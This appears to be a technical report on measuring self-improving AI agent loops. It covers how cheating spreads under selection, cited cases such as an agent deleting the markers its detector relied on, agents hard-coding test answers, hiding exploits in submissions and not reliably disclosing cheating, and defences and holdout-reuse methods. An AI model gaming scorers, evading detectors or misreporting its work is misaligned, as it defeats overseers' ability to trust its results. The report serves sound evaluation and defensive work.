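Cheating on one task in an ordinary evaluation inflates an agent's score by only that task, but an improvement loop can make the exploit part of the strategy. A candidate with the exploit in its code scores higher wherever the exploit works, so the loop keeps that candidate, builds later ones from it, and drops the lower-scoring candidates that don't cheat. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an exploit in an agent's workflow is therefore worse than one agent's cheating, because every descendant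 inherits it.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built Vesper, a system in which coding agents evolve programs. They tested it on packing 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of the radii. Vesper keeps five populations of up to five programs each. It picks the parent of a new program from the top fifth by score 70% of the time, and in a full population the top fifth is a single program. A program that got a record score by cheating would therefore be the parent of about 70% of new programs in its population. Vesper also copies top programs to neighbouring populations after every 50 new programs.

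The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. When Vesper ran without a check for exploits, the stronger of its two models, gpt-5.2-codex, produced programs with scores above 10 billion.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that in the worst search on a transaction-scheduling problem, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had its score. On another problem, planning data transfers between cloud providers, the scorer took its prices from data that the program itself submitted, so a program could submit false prices. Rerunning such a program reproduced the false price exactly, so the researchers could detect this only by comparing the submitted data with the real network. Removing one such exploit cut the measured advantage of an evolutionary method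 over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

A search can also fail to keep a legitimate program. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which stored data a language model should delete to save memory. At iteration 1073 the best program used a promising rule, but the search did not retain it. The program from iteration 1264 exploited the scoring program, so the researchers discarded it and reported the earlier one. They had run only one such search and could not tell whether the earlier program was a lucky find.

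### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Its developers encountered an exploit when they used the system to fix a fault in its language model. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without calling the tool. For example, it might write that all tests had passed when it had run none.

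To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that agent 96 reduced the problem and averaged 1.67 points, while agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers that the detector relied on. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114 and dropped agent 96, which had made real progress.

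The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of exploit was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the checker relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit, so hiding the checker did not protect the markers.

### How often agents cheat

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the testing program once. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. On those nine, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. A loop that includes such tasks in its selection set rewards cheating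 on problems that an honest solution may be unable to pass.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave agents an opportunity to cheat in each of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by putting the reference solution and the tests in a folder they could open. Software recorded every access to these files. When the prompt contained no warning, five agents opened them in 23% to 48% of runs. These rates are lower bounds on cheating in general, because the software did not detect other exploits. They may also include some innocent reading. The folder's description explained the files' purpose but did not forbid reading them, and Claude Opus 5 told the user in one final report that it had used them and offered to start again.

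*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, produced the highest cheating rates. It tested nine agents in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design, board games and software repair. Most tasks imply that the agent should work independently, but contain a clue that leads to forbidden material, such as a rival's submission. Following the clue counts as cheating, in some tasks even if the attempt fails. Average rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

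These figures measure how often agents cheat after honest attempts keep failing, not how often they cheat in everyday work. Several of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly. One checker rejects the correct number of jigsaw pieces, and another accepts only the planted protein sequences. Honest attempts also keep failing in an improvement loop whose score has stopped rising.

Estimates from other evaluations are lower. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs across 13 models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably report it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tasks in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with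 475 runs per model.

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the kind of opportunity it has. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie's problems but on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

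The harness also affects how often a model cheats. Excluding the sycophancy category, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of CheatBench runs in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. A loop that edits the harness could therefore change how often the agent cheats, even if no edit is intended to do so.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. Vesper's reviewer flagged no programs by the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and in CheatBench the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues and followed fewer of those they found. But in EvilGenie, Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. Gabor and colleagues note that the cheating may have moved to tasks harder than theirs.

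### Three estimates for one model

How evaluators treat cheating runs can matter more than the difference between two models. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

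| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Under its usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

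The same choice can reverse a loop's decision. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent runs two prompts on 100 tasks.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 60 | 55 |
| Passed by cheating | 0 | 15 |
| Failed | 40 | 30 |
| Pass rate if cheating counts as success | 60% | 70% |
| Pass rate without the cheating runs | 60% | 65% |
| Pass rate if cheating counts as failure | 60% | 55% |

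Someone who picked the rule after seeing these results could justify either prompt. Before the first run, the company should write down what counts as cheating, whether failed or disclosed attempts count, who decides, and how to score such runs. It should then apply the same rule to both prompts.

Counting cheating as failure is the best default for choosing a strategy, because the company did not get the work it wanted. This rule can understate the model's ability, since an agent that cheated might also have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating runs usually favours the agent that cheats. Roth and colleagues found that agents cheat more on harder tasks, so the remaining runs are disproportionately on easy tasks. Discarding runs also removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks.

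### Keeping the scorer and the answers out of reach

The most direct defence is to score the finished work in a separate environment, with a clean copy of the tests that the agent could never read or change. The scorer should also calculate its results from trusted data. In the cloud problem, a comparison with the real network would have exposed the false prices. In the memory-saving project, the scorer never checked that the output fitted the memory limit, so the search found an exploit in which the program did nothing.

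Completely separating the agent from the scorer is hard because the scorer usually has to run the agent's code. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) recounts how researchers at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass.

Many published benchmarks have such weaknesses. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) lists 331 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, found by instructing models to look for exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) counts 409, or 22%, also out of 1,860. Those 409 include 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Lee and colleagues both developed and tested a Meta-Harness agent. The runs behind a small lead on this benchmark therefore need checking, though the exploitable tasks do not mean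 that their agent cheated.

Fixing one exploit can leave others open. In one task, models found separate exploits that used fake software packages, fake processes and fake programs. A fix can also make the scorer reject honest work, so the developer should rerun known good solutions after each fix.

### Hidden tests

An agent cannot hard-code answers to tests it has never seen. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the problems with sound tests, no hard-coded solution passed all the held-back tests.

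Hidden tests were much less useful for identifying cheats. Nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case, two were hard-coded, and three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. Three other shortcuts passed the hidden tests. A loop can therefore use hidden tests to withhold reward from exploits that fail them, but it should not treat every failure as proof of cheating.

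EvilGenie's other detectors made different errors. The detector for changes to the test files flagged six runs in which Gemini had deleted the testing program, but Gemini's solutions were correct and it was probably tidying up. GPT-5, used as a judge, missed no reward hacks on the sound problems and raised one false alarm. But Codex and Claude Code, whose submissions it judged, had hard-coded only four answers on those problems. Even a judge that missed half of all cheats would have a 6% chance of catching all four. People checked mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged, so the count leaves out any cheat that every method missed.

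### A second review before a candidate becomes a parent

Vesper can have a second agent review each program after scoring. Vesper does not use a program as a parent if the reviewer decides that it exploits the scorer. When gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of them. It flagged 16.6% when the writing agents could also consult records of earlier attempts. Each figure is an average of two searches.

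Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the review improved the search with this model, but it did not raise the best score. In searches without access to the records, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the reviewer, after the researchers removed all scores above 3. In searches with access, the best score was 2.63110 with the reviewer and 2.63599 without. The review uses part of a fixed computing budget, so in the searches without access Vesper tested 338 programs with the reviewer and 452 without.

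On this problem, an upper limit on the score did at least as well as a reviewer. The limit worked because the worst exploits had absurdly high scores, but a program that falsely claimed a score of 2.7 would pass. The reviewer might catch that program, but the paper reports no human check of the reviewer's verdicts, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

Before AlphaEvolve's search began, a critique agent read the users' scoring setup and looked for weaknesses that the developers had seen before. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the agent was effective against common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

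### Planted exploits and explicit instructions

Planted files are a reliable way to detect cheating because software can record each access without judging the agent's intentions. They also let researchers measure whether instructions work. Roth and colleagues tested four increasingly detailed warnings. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid information leaks | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
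|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The vaguest warning is the most realistic, because a developer who knew the exact weakness would fix it. This warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four models but did not help with Gemini. Even the most specific warning left a loophole. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files did not forbid running them.

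In CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, and a reminder to do its own work raised it to 79.6%.

A developer should instruct the agent not to cheat, since adding the instruction takes almost no effort. But if cheating raises the score, prompts without the instruction will tend to score higher, and the improvement loop will delete it. The instruction should therefore go in a part of the harness that the proposer cannot edit.

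### A detector inside the loop

Once a loop rejects every candidate that a detector flags, it selects for candidates that both score well and escape the detector. The detector's mistakes therefore become part of the proxy.

Suppose 8% of new programs exploit the scorer and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of them. Then 0.8% of new programs are exploits that the reviewer misses. In a search of 340 programs, about as many as Vesper tested, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.992³⁴⁰, or 93%. With a reviewer that catches 99% of exploits, the chance is still 24%. A missed exploit can outscore the honest programs and become a parent. Its descendants will tend to share whatever the reviewer overlooked, so the reviewer will then catch a smaller share of exploits than it did at the start.

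*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe replies. A second model scored how unsafe each reply was, and the search began to favour prompts whose harmless replies the second model misclassified as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compared replies instead of scoring them, and this judge was harder to exploit.

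Training creates the same pressure to cheat. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained a model for machine-learning work, using a judge to inspect the model's code and giving flagged code a reward of −0.5. Such a penalty discourages exploits that the judge recognises, but it also rewards the model for disguising them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that even if the judge is updated as the model changes, the model can end up cheating in a better-hidden way.

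METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It also commends OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning. Such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

A developer can still use a detector as a filter, but also needs a check that does not influence the search. For example, people could read a sample of the winning candidate's runs without showing their findings to the proposer. If they find an exploit, the developer should repair the scorer and restart from the most recent ancestor without the exploit, because later candidates may have inherited it. This requires a record of every candidate's parents, such as the archive that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps.

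## Reserving tasks for an unbiased final test

The shop's held-out score of 67% was a fair estimate of how often its last prompt would satisfy the script, because the shop had never used those 200 tickets to write or choose a prompt. If the shop now changes the proposer's instructions, runs the loop again and gets 69% on the same tickets, the second score is less trustworthy because the first one influenced what the shop did next. To get an unbiased final figure, a developer needs a sealed test, a set of held-out tasks that nobody uses for scoring until the loop has finished.

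### How information leaks between the parts

The loop uses the search tasks and the selection set, and the sealed test measures the first and last strategies once. Information can leak between these sets in several ways.

Near-duplicate tasks are the easiest leak to overlook. Hu and Tang separated their held-out items by item number, then found that the exact text of 12 held-out TREC questions also appeared in the pool that supplied their other sets. Of the 144 TREC runs in their main study, 58 had a matching question in the selection set or among the proposer's possible failure examples. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run, and removing all 12 questions barely changed the results. Overlap between agent tasks is harder to find, because two bugs can come from the same faulty function without sharing any text. The shop should group its tickets by customer and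 incident before dividing them, and keep each group within one part.

The failure examples shown to the proposer can also leak information about the selection set. Hu and Tang took these examples from the selection set itself in their exploratory runs, but from a separate pool in their main study. With 16 selection items, inflation after the tenth turn averaged 16.5 points in the exploratory runs and 13.6 in the main study. The leak may explain part of this difference, but the two studies also covered different settings, and the difference is about the size of its standard error.

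If a developer runs the sealed test after every round and keeps the strategy from the highest-scoring round, the test becomes a second selection set, even if the proposer never sees the results.

People can also pass information from the test set into the loop. If a disappointing test result leads the shop's staff to rewrite the proposer's instructions, the next run depends on the test tickets, even though no model has read them. Hu and Tang kept a dated log of which results they had seen before each change of plan. Readers can use such a log to see which later comparisons to treat as exploratory, though it doesn't make the used data unbiased again.

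### Why a held-out set wears out

A strategy's score on held-out tasks is unbiased when the strategy is independent of those tasks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that reusing the tasks breaks this independence, because later strategies depend on earlier scores, which depend on the tasks.

Testing many strategies does limited damage if the developer fixes them all in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k such strategies on n tasks:

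P(any score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For one strategy tested on 200 tasks, this guarantees an error below 9.6 points with 95% probability. For 100 strategies, the margin that holds for all of them at once rises only to 14.4 points.

The bound fails when each strategy can depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt illustrate this with an attack on a test of yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each set it keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 200 questions and 100 random submissions, the final answers would score about 65%, compared with about 59% for the best single submission. On new questions, the attacker would still score 50%. The false gain grows with √(k/n), which rises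 much faster with k than the bound for fixed strategies, where k appears only inside a logarithm.

A language model that rewrites a prompt usually cannot set each answer separately, so it would struggle to carry out this attack. It could approximate the attack by writing rules for particular tasks and keeping those that raise the score.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers many questions about a held-out set while revealing little about it. The developer sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. All the noise comes from Laplace distributions, which usually give numbers near zero and occasionally large ones. For each strategy, the algorithm works as follows:

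1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. It calculates the gap between the strategy's scores on the search tasks and the held-out tasks.
3. It compares the gap with T plus two noise terms. One stays the same until the budget next falls, and the other is new for each strategy.
4. If the gap is no larger, it returns the score on the search tasks.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score plus noise, takes 1 from the budget and draws a new value for the first noise term.

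Suppose the shop sets T at 4 points and the budget at 10, and a prompt passes 80% of the search tickets and 67% of the held-out ones. The two noise terms are +0.6 and −1.1, so the cutoff is 3.5 points. The gap of 13 points exceeds it, so the algorithm adds noise of, say, 0.4 points to the held-out score and returns 67.4%, leaving a budget of 9. If the prompt had passed 78% of the held-out tickets, the gap would have been 2 points and the algorithm would have returned 80%, the search score the shop already knew.

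Because of the noise, changing any one held-out ticket barely changes the probability of each possible answer, a property called differential privacy. The proposer therefore learns too little about individual tickets to fit them. When a strategy does equally well on both sets, the shop learns only that the scores are close.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few strategies overfit the search tasks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, puts the limit on bad hypotheses at roughly the square of the number of held-out items. The constants in these growth rates are large. Dwork and colleagues' theorem calls for about 13 million tasks to give a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 points of the truth, with 80 candidates and a budget of 10. They chose simple constants over tight ones, so the algorithm may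 work with far fewer tasks, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a shop with a few hundred tickets.

Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses. Like REUSE, the framework for accepting changes, it relies on counting the possible sequences of answers. Twenty questions with at most three yeses allow only 1,351 sequences, compared with over a million if the number of yeses were unlimited.

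### The Ladder

The Ladder is an algorithm for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. Each entrant submits predictions repeatedly and sees a score, so the leaderboard needs to show who is ahead without helping entrants fit the test. Blum and Hardt do this by withholding small improvements:

1. Score the new submission on the held-out data.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a margin η, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
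3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the shop uses a margin of 2 points and the best published score is 66%. A new prompt passes 135 of the 200 held-out tickets, or 67.5%. Its lead of 1.5 points is smaller than the margin, so the Ladder returns 66% and the proposer cannot tell whether the prompt did slightly better, slightly worse or far worse. If the prompt had passed 137 tickets, or 68.5%, the Ladder would have published 68%.

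Each rise in the score must exceed the margin, so the score can rise only a limited number of times, which limits what the proposer can learn from any number of submissions. The largest error grows no faster than the cube root of (log k)/n, and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than the square root of the same quantity. As with Thresholdout, the guarantee needs large samples. With 80 candidates and a 5-point margin, it takes tens of thousands of tasks to keep the total error within 10 points.

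Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that computes its margin from the data, as one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. They describe this as a heuristic, roughly equivalent to a significance test at the 15% level. They tested it with their majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Under this attack, a standard leaderboard that published every score became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what the best of the same number of random guesses would reach by luck.

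The Ladder protects a leaderboard less well if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who restarts a loop five times, each with a fresh Ladder on the same tasks, is in the same position as an entrant with five accounts.

### Why large benchmarks have held up under reuse

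Real competitions have shown much less overfitting than these attacks make possible. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions that 200 teams had made to a contest on the website Kaggle to predict the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items and the final ranking used another 8,400. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the final ones, whereas overfitting would have made them do better. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed the rankings.

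Later studies of more data reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final results in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and by a larger margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder and that reuse had not caused the drop.

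One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers are in effect using the Ladder if they only check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best.

As in these cases, successive prompts in an automated loop give many of the same answers, so 80 prompts have fewer chances of a lucky score than 80 unrelated strategies. But the loop is more exposed to inflated scores in other ways. Greedy acceptance keeps any prompt that raises the score even slightly, and the proposer may read failures from the tasks used to score its prompts. A loop with four candidates per round also makes 80 submissions in 20 rounds, whereas the 200 teams made about nine each.

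The size of the test set probably matters most. If 1,785 equally good entries made independent errors on 3,600 pass-or-fail items, the best would gain about 3 points from luck. With 80 equally good prompts and the shop's 50 selection tickets, the best would gain about 17. This fits the results from Hu and Tang's loops, where score inflation fell sharply as the reused selection set grew. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that a test with thousands of items remains reliable after heavy reuse, but they give little reassurance to a developer with only 50 items.

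### SIREN

A score can describe the prompt that won one search, or the performance to expect from a search method in general. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the second aim, which is to measure how well a prompt returned under a given search budget performs on new tasks, averaged over repetitions of the whole search. The paper's method, SIREN, estimates something narrower, because it takes one finished search and its shortlist of candidates as given.

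SIREN needs a pool of tasks that the search never used. It randomly splits this pool in half, ten times in the main experiments. In each split, it uses the scores on one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and calculates their weighted average score on the other half. Within a split, SIREN therefore never uses the same task both to set the weights and to measure the result. The final estimate is the average over all the splits.

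SIREN calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly giving the tasks different random weights and measuring how much the estimate would change. The calculation includes each task's effect on the choice of candidates as well as on their measured performance, and it does not require running the search again.

#### Tests with two tuners and eleven models

Xu and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models with random search and DSPy's MIPROv2 at four search budgets, which gave 176 combinations of subject, model, search method and budget. The search used 100 questions per subject, and the separate pool had more than 1,000. Random search left ten candidates on each shortlist and DSPy left six.

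A table compares SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the highest score on the pool. The reference value is the average result of SIREN's own weighted rule over 100,000 random splits. The table also shows how often each method correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

| Subject and tuner | Highest score minus reference, points | SIREN minus reference, points | Correct verdicts, highest score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
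|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

This comparison exaggerates SIREN's advantage because it measures error against a weighted average of all the candidates' scores instead of the best prompt's score. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. If one of ten candidates scores 40% and the others 30%, the best one gets about 11% of the weight and the weighted average is 31.1%. A developer would deploy the best prompt, but reporting its score as 40% would count as an error of almost 9 points even if that figure were exactly right.

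Xu and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on new data. The highest score was wrong by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and both led to the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases. With over 1,000 unused questions and at most ten candidates, luck raised the highest score very little. Most of the difference in the table arises because the two methods estimate different things.

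#### Assumptions

SIREN's confidence intervals assume that the pool is a random sample of future tasks, independent of the search, and large relative to the shortlist. They also require weights that change smoothly with the scores. If two candidates are nearly tied and the rule always picks the top scorer, one extra pass can move all the weight from one to the other. In simulations of near ties, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with that rule, and at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights.

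The intervals also leave out how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the search. SIREN suits someone who wants to compare tuned models at several budgets and is willing to measure a weighted mixture. The shop, however, has one prompt to deploy and can measure it directly on a sealed test.

### An audit on 64 untouched tasks

Hu and Tang tested a smaller version of this direct measurement. They scored only the starting instruction and the instruction in use after 19 turns, on 64 items that the loop had never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates over 20 turns.

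The table shows how closely audits of different sizes, and the loop's own selection set, estimate the gain. Each figure is the typical (root-mean-square) error in points, measured against 300 other held-out items.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own selection set | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit, 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
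| Audit, 32 items | 64 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit, 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit, 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For loops with 16 selection items, the loop's own figure was 10.8 points too high on average, and its typical error was 15.5 points. The 64-item audit removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own figure was still 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was smaller than the audit's.

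An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in a single run. The average real gain in the loops with 16 items was 6.2 points, only slightly more than the audit's typical error. If an audit measured a gain of 4 points, the 95% interval would run from about −7 to +15. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points on their tasks takes a few hundred items. At a disagreement rate of 10%, the earlier power calculation gives about 300 items for a 5-point gain. More items are needed if an agent's results on the same item vary between runs.

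Each audit also needs new items, because stopping the loop when the results look good would turn the audited items into another selection set.

### Dividing 500 tickets for a loop of 20 rounds

Suppose the shop has 500 tickets and plans 20 rounds with four candidates each. After grouping related tickets, it could use 100 for search, 150 for selection and 250 for the sealed test. The table assumes that two prompts disagree on a quarter of the tickets and that each prompt runs once per ticket, except where noted.

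| Part | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 100 tickets | A kind of failure that affects 3% of tickets, with a 95% chance of at least one example | Whether a fix works on other tickets |
| Selection, 150 tickets | A gain of about 11 points between two prompts | Most single improvements to a working prompt |
| Sealed test, 250 tickets | A total gain of about 9 points, or 5 with four runs per ticket | A total gain of 2 points, with any number of runs |

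Some useless changes will pass the selection set. Testing four candidates on 150 tickets in each round takes 12,000 runs, and the standard error of each measured gain is about 4 points. The final selection score will probably be several points too high, so the shop should not report it as the result.

The sealed test compares only the first and last prompts, so running each once per ticket takes 500 runs. A real gain of 5 points would then have only about a 35% chance of reaching significance. Running each prompt four times per ticket takes 2,000 runs and raises that chance to about 80%, if run noise causes most of the disagreement, as in the earlier example that used DeepSWE-preview's run variance. Even with unlimited reruns, differences between tickets would keep the smallest reliably detectable gain at about 2.7 points.

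Moving 100 tickets from the sealed test to the selection set would help the loop select better prompts, but the smallest gain that a single-run test could reliably detect would rise from 9 points to 11. A shop that only wants a better prompt might accept this, but one that must prove the improvement to others should keep the larger test.

The sealed test would miss some problems however the tickets were split. Wrongful refunds could affect up to 1.2% of tickets even if none appeared among the 250 tested. Staff also still need to read the test runs to catch faults in the script.

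The shop should report the result even if it is disappointing. If the staff change the loop because of it, the next final test needs new tickets, and the 250 used ones can join the search or selection tasks. A shop with 30,000 tickets a year receives 250 in about three days, though its staff still have to check them.

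## What evidence supports a claim of self-improvement

A sealed test can show that the shop's last prompt is better than its first, but not that the loop would find such a prompt again or has become better at writing prompts. Developers often make these wider claims under the name "recursive self-improvement", which means that a system's improvements help it improve further. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims and sets out the evidence each one needs.

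| Claim | Experiment that would establish it | Result that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Compare the first and last systems on tasks unused for any choice, with an independent grader and equal budgets | A higher selection score, or a long list of accepted changes |
| Gains accumulate | Score the versions from several rounds on one fixed set of unused tasks | A rising selection score, or a single test at the end |
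| Gains recur | Rerun the whole loop from the same start and test each final system | Repeated tests of one final system |
| The improvement procedure gets better | Have the earlier and later procedures improve the same system on the same budget, then test the results | A better final system, or a procedure that can edit itself |
| Improvements compound | Repeat that comparison over several generations and find a growing advantage | Selection scores that rise faster and faster |

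None of these claims implies the next. If a loop gains 7 points every time the shop runs it, but always in the first round, its gains recur but do not accumulate. A later procedure can be better than an earlier one even after the score has stopped rising, because the system may have little left to improve. A developer who claims only that the system is better needs only the first experiment.

### A better final system

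A test on tasks not used in the search is only partly independent if the judge that guided the search also scores it, because the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new tasks.

Chen and colleagues express this with a number λ, which measures how much of the search judge's bias the test grader shares. On average,

measured gain = true gain + λ × change in bias

Suppose the shop's judge overrates certainty by 4 points, and the loop has therefore replaced an ordinary prompt of quality 5 with an overconfident one of quality 4. The true gain is −1 point and the change in bias is +4. If the same judge scores the new tickets, λ is 1 and the measured gain is −1 + 4 = 3 points. With a judge that has half the bias, the measured gain is still 1 point. The test shows a loss only if λ is below a quarter.

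Using a judge from another model family does not guarantee a low λ. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned from its own judge's verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other families also accepted many of the wrong answers. To measure λ, a developer needs a reference without the bias, such as a program that checks the property directly or a panel of experts.

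### Gains that appear when nothing has improved

A loop can report progress even if none of its changes help. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the starting prompt, and the errors in their scores are independent. The i-th candidate replaces the incumbent only if it has the highest of the i + 1 scores so far, which has probability 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted changes among N candidates is therefore

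1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For the shop's ten revisions, the formula gives 2.0, and the chance of four or more is 11%. The shop's four accepted revisions are therefore weak evidence that its proposer helps. The formula is only a reference point for real loops. When prompts are scored on the same tickets, they share much of the chance variation in their scores, which makes false gains smaller. Tied scores on 50 tickets also make acceptances rarer.

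A null control measures false progress by running the same loop without the information that should make it work, for instance by shuffling the feedback or testing only changes that cannot help. Suppose the shop's proposer wrote ten rewordings with the same meaning, and the logged score still rose from 62% to 72%. Luck could then account for more than half of the original 18-point rise.

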